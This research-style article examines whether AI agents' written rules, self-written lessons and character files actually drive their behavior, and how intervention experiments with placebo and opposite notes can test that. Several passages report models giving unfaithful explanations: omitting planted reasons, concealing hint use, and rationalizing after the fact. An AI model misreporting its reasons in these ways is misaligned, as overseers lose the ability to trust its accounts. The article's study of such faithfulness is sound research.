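# Do AI agents' written rules and self-descriptions drive their behavior or only describe it?

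## What is a written standing policy, and how can it relate to what an agent does?

An AI agent built on a language model is a program that carries out tasks in steps. The model reads text, such as a request, a file or search results, and writes text in response. The software around it turns some of that output into actions, such as editing a file or sending a message. Many agents also keep notes about how they work. Some notes are rules that a person wrote, such as an instruction to run a project's tests. Others are lessons the agent recorded after a failed task, or a description of its character. All of these are *standing policies*, meaning text that an agent keeps across tasks and that states how it acts or should act.

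The agent's conduct often matches the text, but it is hard to tell whether the text causes that conduct. Understanding this difficulty requires knowing how the text reaches the model.

### How text gets from one session to the next

A language model's output depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and on the text in its input. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps nothing from a session after it ends. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, call this statelessness and treat memory as an external store that makes up for it. Software saves some text to a file or database and later places part of it in the input of a new session. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that each session begins with a fresh context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time.

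Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the cycle as a formula:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

The letter t counts steps. What arrives at step t, such as a user's message or the output of a tool, is x_t. M_t is everything in the store at that moment, and R is the procedure that picks out of M_t whatever will go into the model's input, given x_t. The agent's current goals are g_t. The symbol π stands for the policy, in practice the language model with its weights, which turns these three inputs into the action a_t. ("Policy" in this mathematical sense means the whole mapping from inputs to actions. A standing policy is only a piece of text inside M_t.) A second formula covers the writing of notes:

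M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

The procedure U updates the store using the old store, the input, the action, the feedback o_t from the environment and any reward-like signal r_t.

A note can affect an action through this loop only if R selects it. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of the agent's own notes, whichever comes first. The assistant software OpenClaw inserts several files into the model's instructions on the first turn of a session. It skips blank files and cuts long ones short, according to its *Agent runtime* page.

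A selected note may still have no effect on what the agent does, because a model can give the same output whatever the note contains. Anthropic describes the text in these files as "context, not enforced configuration", and adds that it cannot guarantee strict compliance. A note has *causal efficacy* if changing it, with all else fixed, would change the agent's choices. The formula shows where a note could have this effect, but not whether any particular note does.

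### Who writes the text

Rule files are the most familiar kind of written standing policy. AGENTS.md is a plain text file in a software project that contains instructions for coding agents. More than 60,000 open-source projects use one, according to the official AGENTS.md site. The site's sample file includes the rule "Always run `pnpm lint` and `pnpm test` before committing", which requires the agent to run two checks before it saves a change to the project's history. CLAUDE.md serves the same purpose for Claude Code. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories and found at least one instruction file in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the less popular half.

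A project can have several such files, and they may not agree. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections by hand and found divergent guidance in 16.1%. In Dawarich, a location-history application, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md, so Claude Code and an agent that reads AGENTS.md can start work on the same code with different rules.

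People write most rules of this kind. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,310 of them from 83 projects and defines a rule as text that developers use to constrain and guide the assistant. But agents can also draft them. Claude Code has a command that examines a project and drafts a CLAUDE.md for it, and the AGENTS.md site says that most coding agents will produce a first version of that file on request.

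Lessons from past attempts are usually *self-written*, meaning that the agent writes them rather than its user or developer. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. After each task, a language model judges without an answer key whether the attempt succeeded. The system then extracts a few lessons and stores each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer body. For a new task, it finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the model's instructions. A lesson might read, "Look through every page of results before reporting a total." Such text is *condensed experience*, and the full record of the attempt behind it is *raw experience*.

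Authorship can be mixed here too. If a user asks Claude to remember to "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves the note, but the user chose the policy.

A character file describes what the agent is like. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is titled "Who You Are" and includes lines such as "Be resourceful before asking." The developers wrote the template, but its last line gives the agent permission to change it: "This file is yours to evolve." After some months of use, a reader may be unable to tell whether a sentence came from the developers, the user or the agent.

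### Four ways a note and a habit can match

Any of these files could contain the note "I always run the tests before I report a task as done." Tests are small programs that check whether the code still works. *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of what such files contain, lists testing among the most common kinds of instruction. Suppose a coding agent has this note in its store and does run the tests every time.

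The note may drive the agent's behavior. In that case, the model runs the tests because the software placed the sentence in its input. Without the sentence, the model would have made its edit and reported success without testing it.

Training may instead have given the model both a habit of testing and a tendency to describe itself as careful. The text and the behavior would then have a *common cause*, a disposition of the model that produces both. Neither the note nor the test run causes the other, so the agent would keep testing if the note were deleted.

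In a third case, the agent acts first and writes the policy afterward. Suppose an agent runs the tests on Monday because the user's message mentioned a failing one. At the end of the session it has to write down how it works, and it writes that it always runs the tests. That policy played no part in Monday's choice. It is a *post-hoc rationalization*, a reason that is given after a choice and did not produce it. Systems that have agents write lessons from their own attempts can produce such rationalizations. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reprints the prompt that ReasoningBank uses after a failure. The prompt tells the model to reflect first on why the attempt failed and then write at most three lessons. The model's explanation may be correct, but the prompt includes no step that tests it.

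Finally, the note and the test run may be unrelated. Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that the software executes at fixed points whatever the model decides. An administrator might have set up a hook that runs the tests, while the user, who doesn't know about the hook, pasted in the note from a template found online. In that case, the hook causes the test run and the note comes from the template, so neither causes the other and they share no common cause.

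Suppose a log of twenty sessions shows the commands that ran in each one and the text of the note at the end. Every entry is the same: the note, a test run, and a report that the task is done. Four explanations fit this log. If the note drives the conduct, the user wrote it before the first session and it caused all twenty test runs. If there is a common cause, the habit produced both the runs and the note. If the note is a rationalization, each of the twenty requests happened to mention a failing test, and the agent wrote the same sentence again after each run. If the hook ran the tests, it would have done so whatever the note said, or without a note at all. A log that also showed when the note was written would help a little, because a note written on Friday cannot have caused Thursday's test run. But the note may have had no effect on the following Monday's run either.

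Neither a good nor a poor match between a note and an agent's behavior shows whether the note affects that behavior. Suppose an agent would test in four sessions out of ten without the note and does so in seven out of ten with it. Its *compliance* (whether it does what the note states) fails in three sessions out of ten, but the note still makes it test more often.

Records from actual projects have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues examined 160 changes to rules that developers had written, and found that the share of project files that followed the rule rose from 49.14% before the change to 72.13% after it. The rule may have changed what the agent did. But a developer who has just settled on a convention may both write the rule and correct the code by hand, in which case the developer's decision explains both changes. Project records can also understate a rule's effect. Of the 99 practitioners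 in the same study's survey, 77.78% reported that they change rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, and Anthropic advises users to add an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. Rules about testing may therefore be most common where agents tend to skip tests, so a comparison across projects could find less testing in projects with the rule even if the rule helps. Separating these cases requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the stored text while everything else stays the same.

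### Anscombe's shopping list

When such a note and the agent's conduct disagree, which one is mistaken depends on whether the note is meant to guide the conduct or record it. The standard example comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957, section 32). A man goes round town with a shopping list that he or his wife has written, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up word for word the same. But suppose the word on the paper is "butter" and the man has bought margarine. If the paper is the shopping list, Anscombe writes, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance", and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the paper is the detective's record, that is the right correction, because the mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction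 of fit*, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because the purchases ought to fit the shopper's list, whereas the detective's list ought to fit the purchases.

An agent with the note "I always run the tests" might report a task as done without having run them. If the note is an instruction, the agent has made an error and should go back and run the tests. If it is a record of the agent's habits, the note is false and should be corrected by removing "always". The grammar doesn't settle which it is. The note has the form of a report, but a user may put it in a character file so that the agent will run the tests.

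Philosophers disagree about how much the idea can support. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that the two directions are not opposite versions of a single relation, and that Anscombe never held that they were. On Frost's reading, she was comparing a belief, which is a state of mind that can be mistaken, with an action, which is a kind of event that can go wrong. That objection matters for theories of belief and desire, but it does not undermine the distinction needed for an agent's notes, between a mistake in the text and a mistake in the act.

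A text's direction of fit is also separate from its effects. If the man leaves his wife's list in his pocket and buys butter out of habit, the list is still an order, though it had no effect. If he finds the detective's record on the kitchen table a week later and shops from it, the record guides what he buys, though it was written to describe what he had bought. Both a text's purpose and its effect bear on when another party may treat an agent's note as a commitment.

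An agent's notes ordinarily start as a record of what happened and become instructions for what to do. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* tells the agent to document its mistakes so that it does not repeat them, and to write down a user's stable preferences as directives that begin with words like "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". Suppose a user asks for shorter replies on three occasions, and the agent writes "Prefer short replies." The line describes the user, so it is wrong if the user wanted short replies only on those occasions. It also instructs the agent, so if the line is right and the agent sends a long reply anyway, the agent has made a mistake.

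A note's role can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose the agent writes the note about tests at the end of its first session. In the second formula, U adds the note to the store after the agent has acted, so it can only describe those actions. In the second session, R places the note in the input, where it may influence what the agent does. Du calls this a feedback loop, in which decisions determine what gets written and the writing shapes later decisions, and warns that one bad entry can contaminate the store for many steps. Some months later, the user switches to a newer model that runs tests without being told to. The note still enters the input every session, but it no longer changes what the agent does. Anthropic evidently expects this to happen, since Claude Code has an audit command that checks for instructions written for older models, among other problems. Whether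 a note drives behavior therefore depends on which model reads it, when, and what choice the model faces.

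## How can an experiment tell a rule that drives behavior from one that only describes it?

An experimenter can change an agent's written rule and see whether the agent then acts differently. Observing the agent is not enough, because the rule and the behavior may have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives a standard example. When the air pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls and a storm soon follows. The reading predicts the storm, but forcing the mercury down would not cause one.

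Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes the general point with diseases and symptoms. Someone who knew exactly how often each symptom accompanies each disease still couldn't tell whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. Those figures cover only what happens when no one intervenes, and curing a symptom is an intervention. More observations of the same kind don't help, so twenty thousand logged sessions would leave the cause of the test runs as uncertain as twenty would.

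### Setting the text by hand

Pearl's notation distinguishes the two questions. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability that Y is y among the cases where X happens to be x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would be y if someone set X to x in every case. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, wrote "set" where later work has "do", and defined the operation on a causal model, which is a list of equations that each give one variable's value in terms of its causes. Intervening on X replaces its equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.

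*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works out the simplest case of a common cause. A variable U equals 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it. If we observe that X = 1, we can be certain that Y = 1, but if we set X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 remains p. Suppose that half of a company's agents run on a model that writes "I always run the tests" in its notes and always runs them. The other half run on a model that does neither. Every agent with that line in its notes runs the tests, and no agent without it does. If an engineer then pastes the line into every agent's notes and it has no effect, still only half of the agents will run the tests.

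An experimenter can perform this operation almost literally on an agent by setting one entry in the store M_t, in Du's formula for the agent's action, and keeping the model, task, goals and other entries unchanged. Each run should start from the same saved copy of the project, and the software should prevent the agent from rewriting the entry during the run. The experimenter also has to check that the retrieval procedure R put the entry in the model's input, since otherwise a null result may only mean that the model never read it. Randomly assigning versions of the entry to runs protects against unplanned changes, such as a model update during the experiment.

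An agent's own account of why it ran the tests isn't good evidence, although asking for one would be much easier than running an experiment. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number some turns later. Suppose the software picks the model's words by a fixed rule up to that question and samples them at random only for the last answer. Different runs can then produce different numbers even though the model was in the same state in all of them until the final answer, so the number can't report an earlier choice that differed between runs. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of inferring such a choice from the answer "deferred commitment" and extends the point to reasons, since an explanation that a model gives after an act doesn't show that the reason was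 there before it.

An experiment with planted reasons supports the same conclusion. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, for instance that it must avoid Einstein because it hates humans. The models usually left Einstein out. When asked why, they named the planted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, depending on the model, and otherwise gave unrelated explanations. With milder planted reasons, the range was 14.2% to 70.9%. The experimenters knew what had changed the lists only because they had inserted the reason themselves.

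### Three differences

Let T stand for the event that the agent runs the tests before it reports a task as done. The experimenter prepares four versions of the store: one with the note, one without it, one with a *placebo text* (similar in form and length but without the relevant content) and one with a note to the opposite effect. Three differences follow, each of them a case of the measure that Pearl gives for the effect of a treatment:

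- *presence effect* = P(T | do(note)) − P(T | do(no note))
- *content effect* = P(T | do(note)) − P(T | do(placebo text))
- *reversal effect* = P(T | do(note)) − P(T | do(opposite note))

All the figures in this table are invented, and agent A is the running example.

| Agent | No note | Placebo text | Note | Opposite note | Presence effect | Content effect | Reversal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
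| A | 70% | 80% | 90% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points | 60 points |
| B | 95% | 95% | 96% | 15% | 1 point | 1 point | 81 points |
| C | 40% | 42% | 80% | 75% | 40 points | 38 points | 5 points |

Agent A's presence effect of 20 points means that it runs tests in 20 more tasks out of every 100 when it has the note. A user needs to know this before deleting the note. But a placebo text that doesn't mention tests produces half of the increase, perhaps because any orderly file of working notes makes the project look well run and the model acts accordingly. Only the remaining 10 points, the content effect, are due to the note's statement about testing.

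The reversal effect of 60 points shows that the agent's conduct depends heavily on which policy the text contains. It combines the effects of both notes, since the original raises the rate by 20 points compared with no note and the opposite lowers it by 40. Reporting that the rule "changes behavior by 60 points" would therefore overstate the existing rule's effect by a factor of three.

Agent C shows why the content effect isn't enough to establish that an agent obeys its note. Its note raises testing by 38 points over the placebo text, but a note against testing raises it almost as much. The agent apparently responds to the mention of tests, largely regardless of whether the note is for or against them.

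A placebo text should closely match the real rule in length, voice and position in the file, but concern a different behavior. For "I always run the tests before I report a task as done," a placebo might be "I always use short names for variables when I write a new function." A row of dots would match only the length, and the model may respond differently just because the input is odd. Even an ordinary sentence might unexpectedly affect whether the model runs the tests, so it is safer to use several placebo texts and compare them with one another.

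The opposite note can either deny the original or state a contrary policy. "I don't always run the tests" is a denial, but an agent that runs them nine times in ten still fully conforms to it. "I never run the tests before I report a task as done" makes a better comparison because following it requires different behavior.

### When deleting the note changes almost nothing

Agent B tests in 95% of tasks without the note and 96% with it. A study that only deleted the note would conclude that the text does nothing. That would be nearly right about the agent's present behavior, because the model has the habit anyway. But with the opposite note the rate falls to 15%, so a note can change the agent's behavior when it contradicts the habit.

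A note's current effect is therefore separate from the effect an edited note could have. The presence and content effects measure the current effect, which matters to someone who wants to explain why the agent tests or is thinking of shortening the file. The reversal effect is evidence about what an edited note could do, which matters to anyone who worries that a careless colleague or an attacker might rewrite the line. B's 81 points don't prove that the existing note drives its testing, because a note that only describes a habit would produce the same figures in an agent that also obeys instructions.

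Hao and colleagues' lists show this pattern. The three models included the expected item in more than 99% of answers when no sentence was planted, and a planted sentence against it lowered that rate by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason given. A planted sentence in favor of an expected item such as Einstein could hardly have raised the rate, so an experimenter who tried only that kind would have concluded that the models ignore their written reasoning.

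A note can't measurably increase testing if the agent already tests nearly every time without it. The experimenter can instead choose tasks in which the agent tests about half the time without the note. If it nearly always tests when the tests take five seconds, the experimenter can use projects where they take twenty minutes.

A near-zero presence effect doesn't explain why the note and the conduct match. The two could share a cause, the note could be a post-hoc rationalization, or the match could be a coincidence, and all three would predict a near-zero effect. The edit shows whether the note makes a difference. If it makes none, finding out where the note came from takes other evidence, such as when it was written.

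### How many runs it takes

An agent given the same task twice may test once and skip the tests the next time, so each percentage in the table has to come from many runs. For two rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of runs needed in each arm (each version of the store):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling agent A's 80% with the placebo text from its 90% with the note requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196 runs per arm, or 392 for this comparison. With 20 runs per arm, chance alone would typically throw off the observed difference by about 11 points, which is more than the 10-point effect.

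The other comparisons need very different numbers of runs. Detecting Agent A's presence effect, 70% against 90%, takes about 59 runs per arm. Its reversal effect takes fewer than ten by the same formula, which is rough for such small numbers. Agent B's one-point difference, 95% against 96%, would take about 6,700 per arm. The reversal effect is the most likely to exaggerate what the note contributes, yet experimenters may be tempted to rely on it because it takes the fewest runs to detect.

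The formula assumes that the runs are independent draws from the tasks of interest. If all 196 use the same bug in the same project, the result is precise only for that bug. It is better to spread the runs over many tasks and give the agent each task under every version of the note. Differences in task difficulty then affect all the arms equally, and comparing the arms task by task can remove them.

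### What to measure and what to hold still

The experiment should measure compliance, which is whether the agent did what the note states. Most benchmarks instead record whether the agent solved the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the note raises testing from 70% to 90% of tasks, but the success rate only rises from 60% to 61% because most of the agent's edits were either already right or beyond its ability to fix. Measuring only success would show almost no effect, although the note clearly changed the agent's behavior. Success may also rise while the agent ignores the rule about tests, for example if the file happens to mention where the important code is. Compliance should be measured from the record of commands that the software executed, not from the agent's own statement that it ran the tests.

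An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. Deleting a note shortens the input and moves everything after it. Adding one can keep other text from loading. Once Claude Code's index of notes has reached its 200-line limit, a new line at the top cuts off the last one. If the lost line was the command for running the tests, the agent may test less often, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute that to the added note. Replacing a note with another of the same length avoids most of these problems, which is a second reason to include a placebo arm.

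Agents that write their own lessons are also harder to test, because the lessons from one task affect the next and small accidents can accumulate. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two systems with self-written notes: ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. GPT-5-mini both carried out the tasks on websites and wrote the notes. Earlier studies had mostly reported a single pass through the tasks in a fixed order. Ye and colleagues made three passes for each setting and also tried two shuffled orders.

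On WebArena, a set of 812 such tasks, the agent succeeded in 54.8% without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. A statistical test on the three passes gave p = 0.23, so a gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time even if the memory had no effect. The memory also often made results less stable. Across twelve groups of tasks and two systems, the spread between passes grew in 17 of 24 cases. On the 180 tasks that use GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst passes differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Someone who ran each version once could easily have reported a gain or loss of several points that was only noise.

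Task order mattered more. WebArena's default order begins with easy tasks, so the success rate of the agent without memory starts at about 75% and later falls below 40%. ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on average in this order but lost 4.5 in the shuffled orders. An agent without memory carries nothing from one task to the next, so the order shouldn't affect it, and the loss most likely comes from the notes. Ye and colleagues read the notes and found advice to use programming interfaces that the agent couldn't reach because it had only a browser. Giving the note-writing model better information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

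These results compare the success of an agent with a whole memory system to that of an agent with none. There was no placebo text, and nobody counted how often the agents followed a given lesson. One episode gives better evidence about cause. In some passes the map website failed to load, and the agent estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance over the earth's surface. That sometimes produced a correct answer, and the agent recorded the trick as a lesson. The earlier the agent recorded the lesson, the more often it later retrieved the lesson and used the formula. The lesson may well have spread the habit, but a website that keeps failing would also lead an agent to keep using the formula, with or without a note. The failures could therefore have caused both the early lesson and the later use. Deleting the lesson halfway through some passes would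 separate its effect from the website's.

If the experimenter freezes the store after such a deletion, the result is the effect of the deleted text on the agent's choices. If the agent keeps writing, the result also includes the effects of every later lesson that the deletion changed. This second result is closer to what a user would experience, but it needs far more data because each full pass through the tasks counts as one observation. In either design, the runs with and without the deletion should use the same tasks in the same order, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison with several orders.

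### Edits to a model's written reasoning

The method comes from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before answering. Models often answer better when they do this. The steps look like an explanation of the answer, but in 2023 it was unclear whether the answer depended on them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed reasoning that a model had written and looked at what the model answered next.

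The researchers made four kinds of change to a model's written reasoning on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off early, which resembles deleting a note. They also put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. In one example, the original reasoning multiplied 30% by 24% and got 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67%, a wrong answer. The third change replaced the whole text with rows of dots, as a placebo to test whether the extra computation that a longer input allows would help by itself. The dots did not improve accuracy and slightly reduced it on some question sets. For the fourth change, another model reworded the reasoning. This made almost no difference, so the benefit apparently came from the meaning of the steps. A reworded version would be a useful fifth arm in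 an experiment on notes, to test whether their effect also comes from their meaning.

The effect of the written reasoning varied widely. On algebra word problems, the model gave different answers with and without its full reasoning in more than 60% of cases, compared with under 10% on three sets of school-level science questions. The study also shows that accuracy scores can hide an effect. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, written reasoning improved accuracy by only one point, yet cutting it short changed the model's answers more than on any other set except the algebra problems. In seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could often find the answer without the steps. Similarly, a note would have little effect on an agent whose habits were strong enough to make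 it redundant.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that the influence of written reasoning depends on the task and the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer and made the model continue from the altered step. For Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on exam questions and 41% on hard reasoning problems. They distinguish whether a model needs its reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues tested by cutting it, from whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next. This distinction is close to the one between the presence and reversal effects. Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that reasoning models mostly didn't admit to using them. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that better answers could come from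 the visible text, the added computation or the model's hidden states, and gives most weight to experiments that keep the amount of computation equal. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the four edits from 2023 across languages and concludes that written reasoning is more faithful in languages for which less text exists. Since the results vary so much, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers who use written reasoning as evidence to test its faithfulness each time and report the result.

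These figures don't carry over directly to an agent's notes. A model writes its reasoning for the question in front of it, moments before it answers, whereas a note may be months old and written by someone else. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues planted the same sentence in different places. The model treated it as the user's wish when it appeared in the user's message, and wrote as if the decision were its own only when it appeared in the model's own reasoning. Stored notes enter the input as instructions or reference material, so they need separate experiments.

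### Estimating the effect of a single memory

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, turns the comparison into a way of choosing which stored text to show the model. Most systems pick the entries whose wording is most similar to the request. Causal Memory Intervention first collects candidates in a similar way and then has the model answer the request three times for each one: with no memory, with that memory alone and with an altered version of it. A scoring function s compares each answer with the expected one, and two differences follow:

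Utility(m) = s(with m) − s(no memory)

Stability(m) = s(with m) − s(altered m)

The system keeps a memory if its utility is above zero and its stability is at least zero. Utility is the presence effect of one entry on answer quality. Stability resembles a content effect if the alteration removes what matters in the entry.

The test set had 87 questions about long conversations and 491 memory entries. GPT-5 helped build the entries from the conversations; neither a user nor the agent wrote them. Some were deliberately misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, entries meant to be useful raised the score by an average of 0.307, while irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones by 0.033. So the method can detect the influence of a single piece of text. The stability figures are harder to interpret. The average for useful entries was only 0.027, so the altered versions helped nearly as much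 as the originals. Either the alterations left the important facts in place, or much of the benefit didn't depend on those facts.

When used to run an agent, the method produced answers about as good as the alternatives did, scoring 0.846 against 0.839 for ordinary retrieval by similarity. It selected none of the 54 harmful entries, while ordinary retrieval selected nearly all of them. But the system could use labels that marked entries as harmful, and Srivastava acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that an agent could work out the entries' roles for itself. The scoring function also needs the expected answer, which an agent in real use doesn't have.

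An experimenter studying standing policies could keep the design and change the score s to record whether the agent ran the tests. It then also matters whether the experimenter tests each entry alone or deletes entries from the full store, because projects often contain the same rule twice, for example in AGENTS.md and in the agent's own notes. Causal Memory Intervention tests each entry alone, so it could show that both copies affect behavior. Deleting one copy at a time from the full store may show no effect, since the other copy is still there. Deleting both at once would reveal the effect.

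## What happens when an agent's stored lessons are emptied, scrambled or swapped?

Damaging the full records of an agent's past attempts (its raw experience) usually makes it worse at its tasks, but damaging its condensed lessons mostly doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this difference in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by editing the stored text of four agent systems, using 13 language models and nine sets of tasks.

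They call an agent faithful to its experience if changing that experience changes what the agent does, which is the same as causal efficacy. But the scores they compared mostly measured how often agents succeeded at tasks, not how often they followed their stored lessons.

### Four systems and seven edits

In all four systems, language models wrote the lessons, and the agent's model keeps the same weights throughout. In ExpeL, the model first works through a set of training tasks. The system keeps the successful attempts as raw experience, and the same model writes general lessons from its successes and failures. The store then stays fixed while the agent takes on new tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its store of advice, partial solutions and bits of code after every task, and also retrieves similar past questions with their answers. ReasoningBank gives the agent lessons but no full records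 of past attempts. G-Memory, which serves teams of agents, holds lessons, records that people selected beforehand, and records that the agents collected as they worked.

The tasks included factual and scientific questions, mathematics, shopping and other tasks on websites, and ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands for actions such as picking up or heating an object.

An example from ExpeL shows what the edits looked like. The agent had to find out why the wife of a Russian grand duke died. Its store supplied the record of an earlier question, which of two men died first, with a search for each man, the dates that came back and the correct answer. The researchers made three changes to such records:

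- *Empty* left the heading "Here are some examples:" with nothing under it.
- *Shuffle* put the steps in random order, so that the record opened with the verdict that the answer was correct.
- *Irrelevant* substituted a record from an unrelated task. In the example, the question asks for a birthplace, the searches concern two mathematicians and the final answer is "yes".

The same agent also had two lessons. One advised it to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, the other to add context to a query that keeps returning the wrong thing. The researchers made four changes to these:

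| Edit | What the agent read in place of the two lessons |
|---|---|
| Empty | Only the heading that introduces the lessons |
| Corrupt | The same lessons with markers such as "[CORRUPTED_561]" in place of some words |
| Irrelevant | "Literature contains various genres and styles" and a similar sentence about art |
| Filler | Dots, asterisks, dollar signs and number signs |

The researchers removed the whole section, including its heading, in one further condition. In every other condition they kept the heading, which introduces the text below it as experience from a similar task for the agent to use as a reference.

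Some of these edits are weaker tests than their names suggest. In the corrupted example, the advice to look up the exact name is still readable, so an agent could follow it and score as before. The researchers' description of this edit also mentions inverting conditions and replacing verbs, which would be a stronger test. The irrelevant lessons come closest to a placebo, but they are brief remarks about art, whereas the originals are long instructions. The irrelevant record isn't neutral either, because it demonstrates answering "yes" to a question about a place. No arm gave the agent a lesson that systematically advised the opposite, so the experiment doesn't measure whether opposite advice would reverse the agent's behavior.

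### What damaged records and damaged lessons did

G-Memory gives the clearest figures. Its agents, running on the large open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B, completed 78.4% of ALFWorld tasks with the store intact. Replacing the pre-selected records with irrelevant ones lowered the completion rate to 47.8%, while emptying the records the agents had collected themselves lowered it by 6.8 points. When the researchers replaced the lessons with filler, the agents still completed 77.6%, a loss of one task out of 134.

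ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet showed the same contrast with GPT-4o, and it held when Zhao and colleagues repeated the work with stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In those repeat tests, emptying the records hurt performance about as much as replacing them with irrelevant ones, so misleading content can't be the only cause of the loss. The lack of correctly formatted examples can't be the only cause either, because the irrelevant records kept the format. The agents apparently use what a record contains about a similar task.

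There were exceptions. On graduate-level science and professional-level engineering questions, editing the records and editing the lessons had comparable effects. On FEVER, where the agent checks claims against Wikipedia, damaging the records had less effect than in the simulated household.

### Lessons that help even as punctuation

ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory give an agent both records and lessons. The lessons may repeat what the records show, so damaging the lessons alone could make their effect look smaller than it is. ReasoningBank avoids this problem by giving its agents only lessons. Zhao and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of website tasks from WebArena: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a map.

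Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups. Replacing them with irrelevant sentences or filler barely lowered it, and some edits raised it slightly. Tests with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

The presence effect on success is therefore positive, and the content effect is close to zero. Taken at face value, a few lines of punctuation under the right heading help the agent about as much as its own lessons do. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. The heading alone could be enough, for instance if telling a model that it has relevant experience makes it explore the website more patiently. They did not test that explanation, and it is slightly at odds with Lanham and colleagues' finding that rows of dots didn't help a model.

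How precisely the content effect can be measured depends on the number of tasks. WebArena has 187 shopping tasks and 109 map tasks. If the agent succeeds at about half, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two single passes by about 5 points on the shopping tasks and 7 on the map tasks, though comparing the passes task by task can reduce this. Ouyang and colleagues, who built ReasoningBank, reported that it outperformed agents without memory by 8.3% on WebArena with the same Gemini model. If half of such a gain, about 4 points, came from what the lessons say, detecting it would take roughly 2,450 runs per arm by the standard formula, and the four task groups together have 584 tasks. A score that "barely changed" is therefore consistent with the lessons' content having no effect or supplying half the benefit.

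The presence effect also needs some caution, since the gain Ye and colleagues found from ReasoningBank was small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues found a fall in all four of their groups, which is better evidence than a fall in one. But if removing the lessons had no effect and each group were equally likely to go up or down, all four would still fall one time in sixteen.

### Why the content of lessons might count for little

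Zhao and colleagues propose three causes: the lessons are too vague, the model gives more weight to what has just happened, and some tasks don't require experience at all.

Vagueness is a plausible explanation, judging from the example alone. Looking up an exact name when results are ambiguous is good advice for almost any search, and a capable model may do it unprompted. But one of the paper's results seems to count against vagueness as the whole explanation. In ExpeL the model writes its own lessons, and larger models should write better ones, yet six Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters all remained insensitive to damaged lessons. However, larger models may also need the lessons less, so sensitivity could stay low even if the lessons improve.

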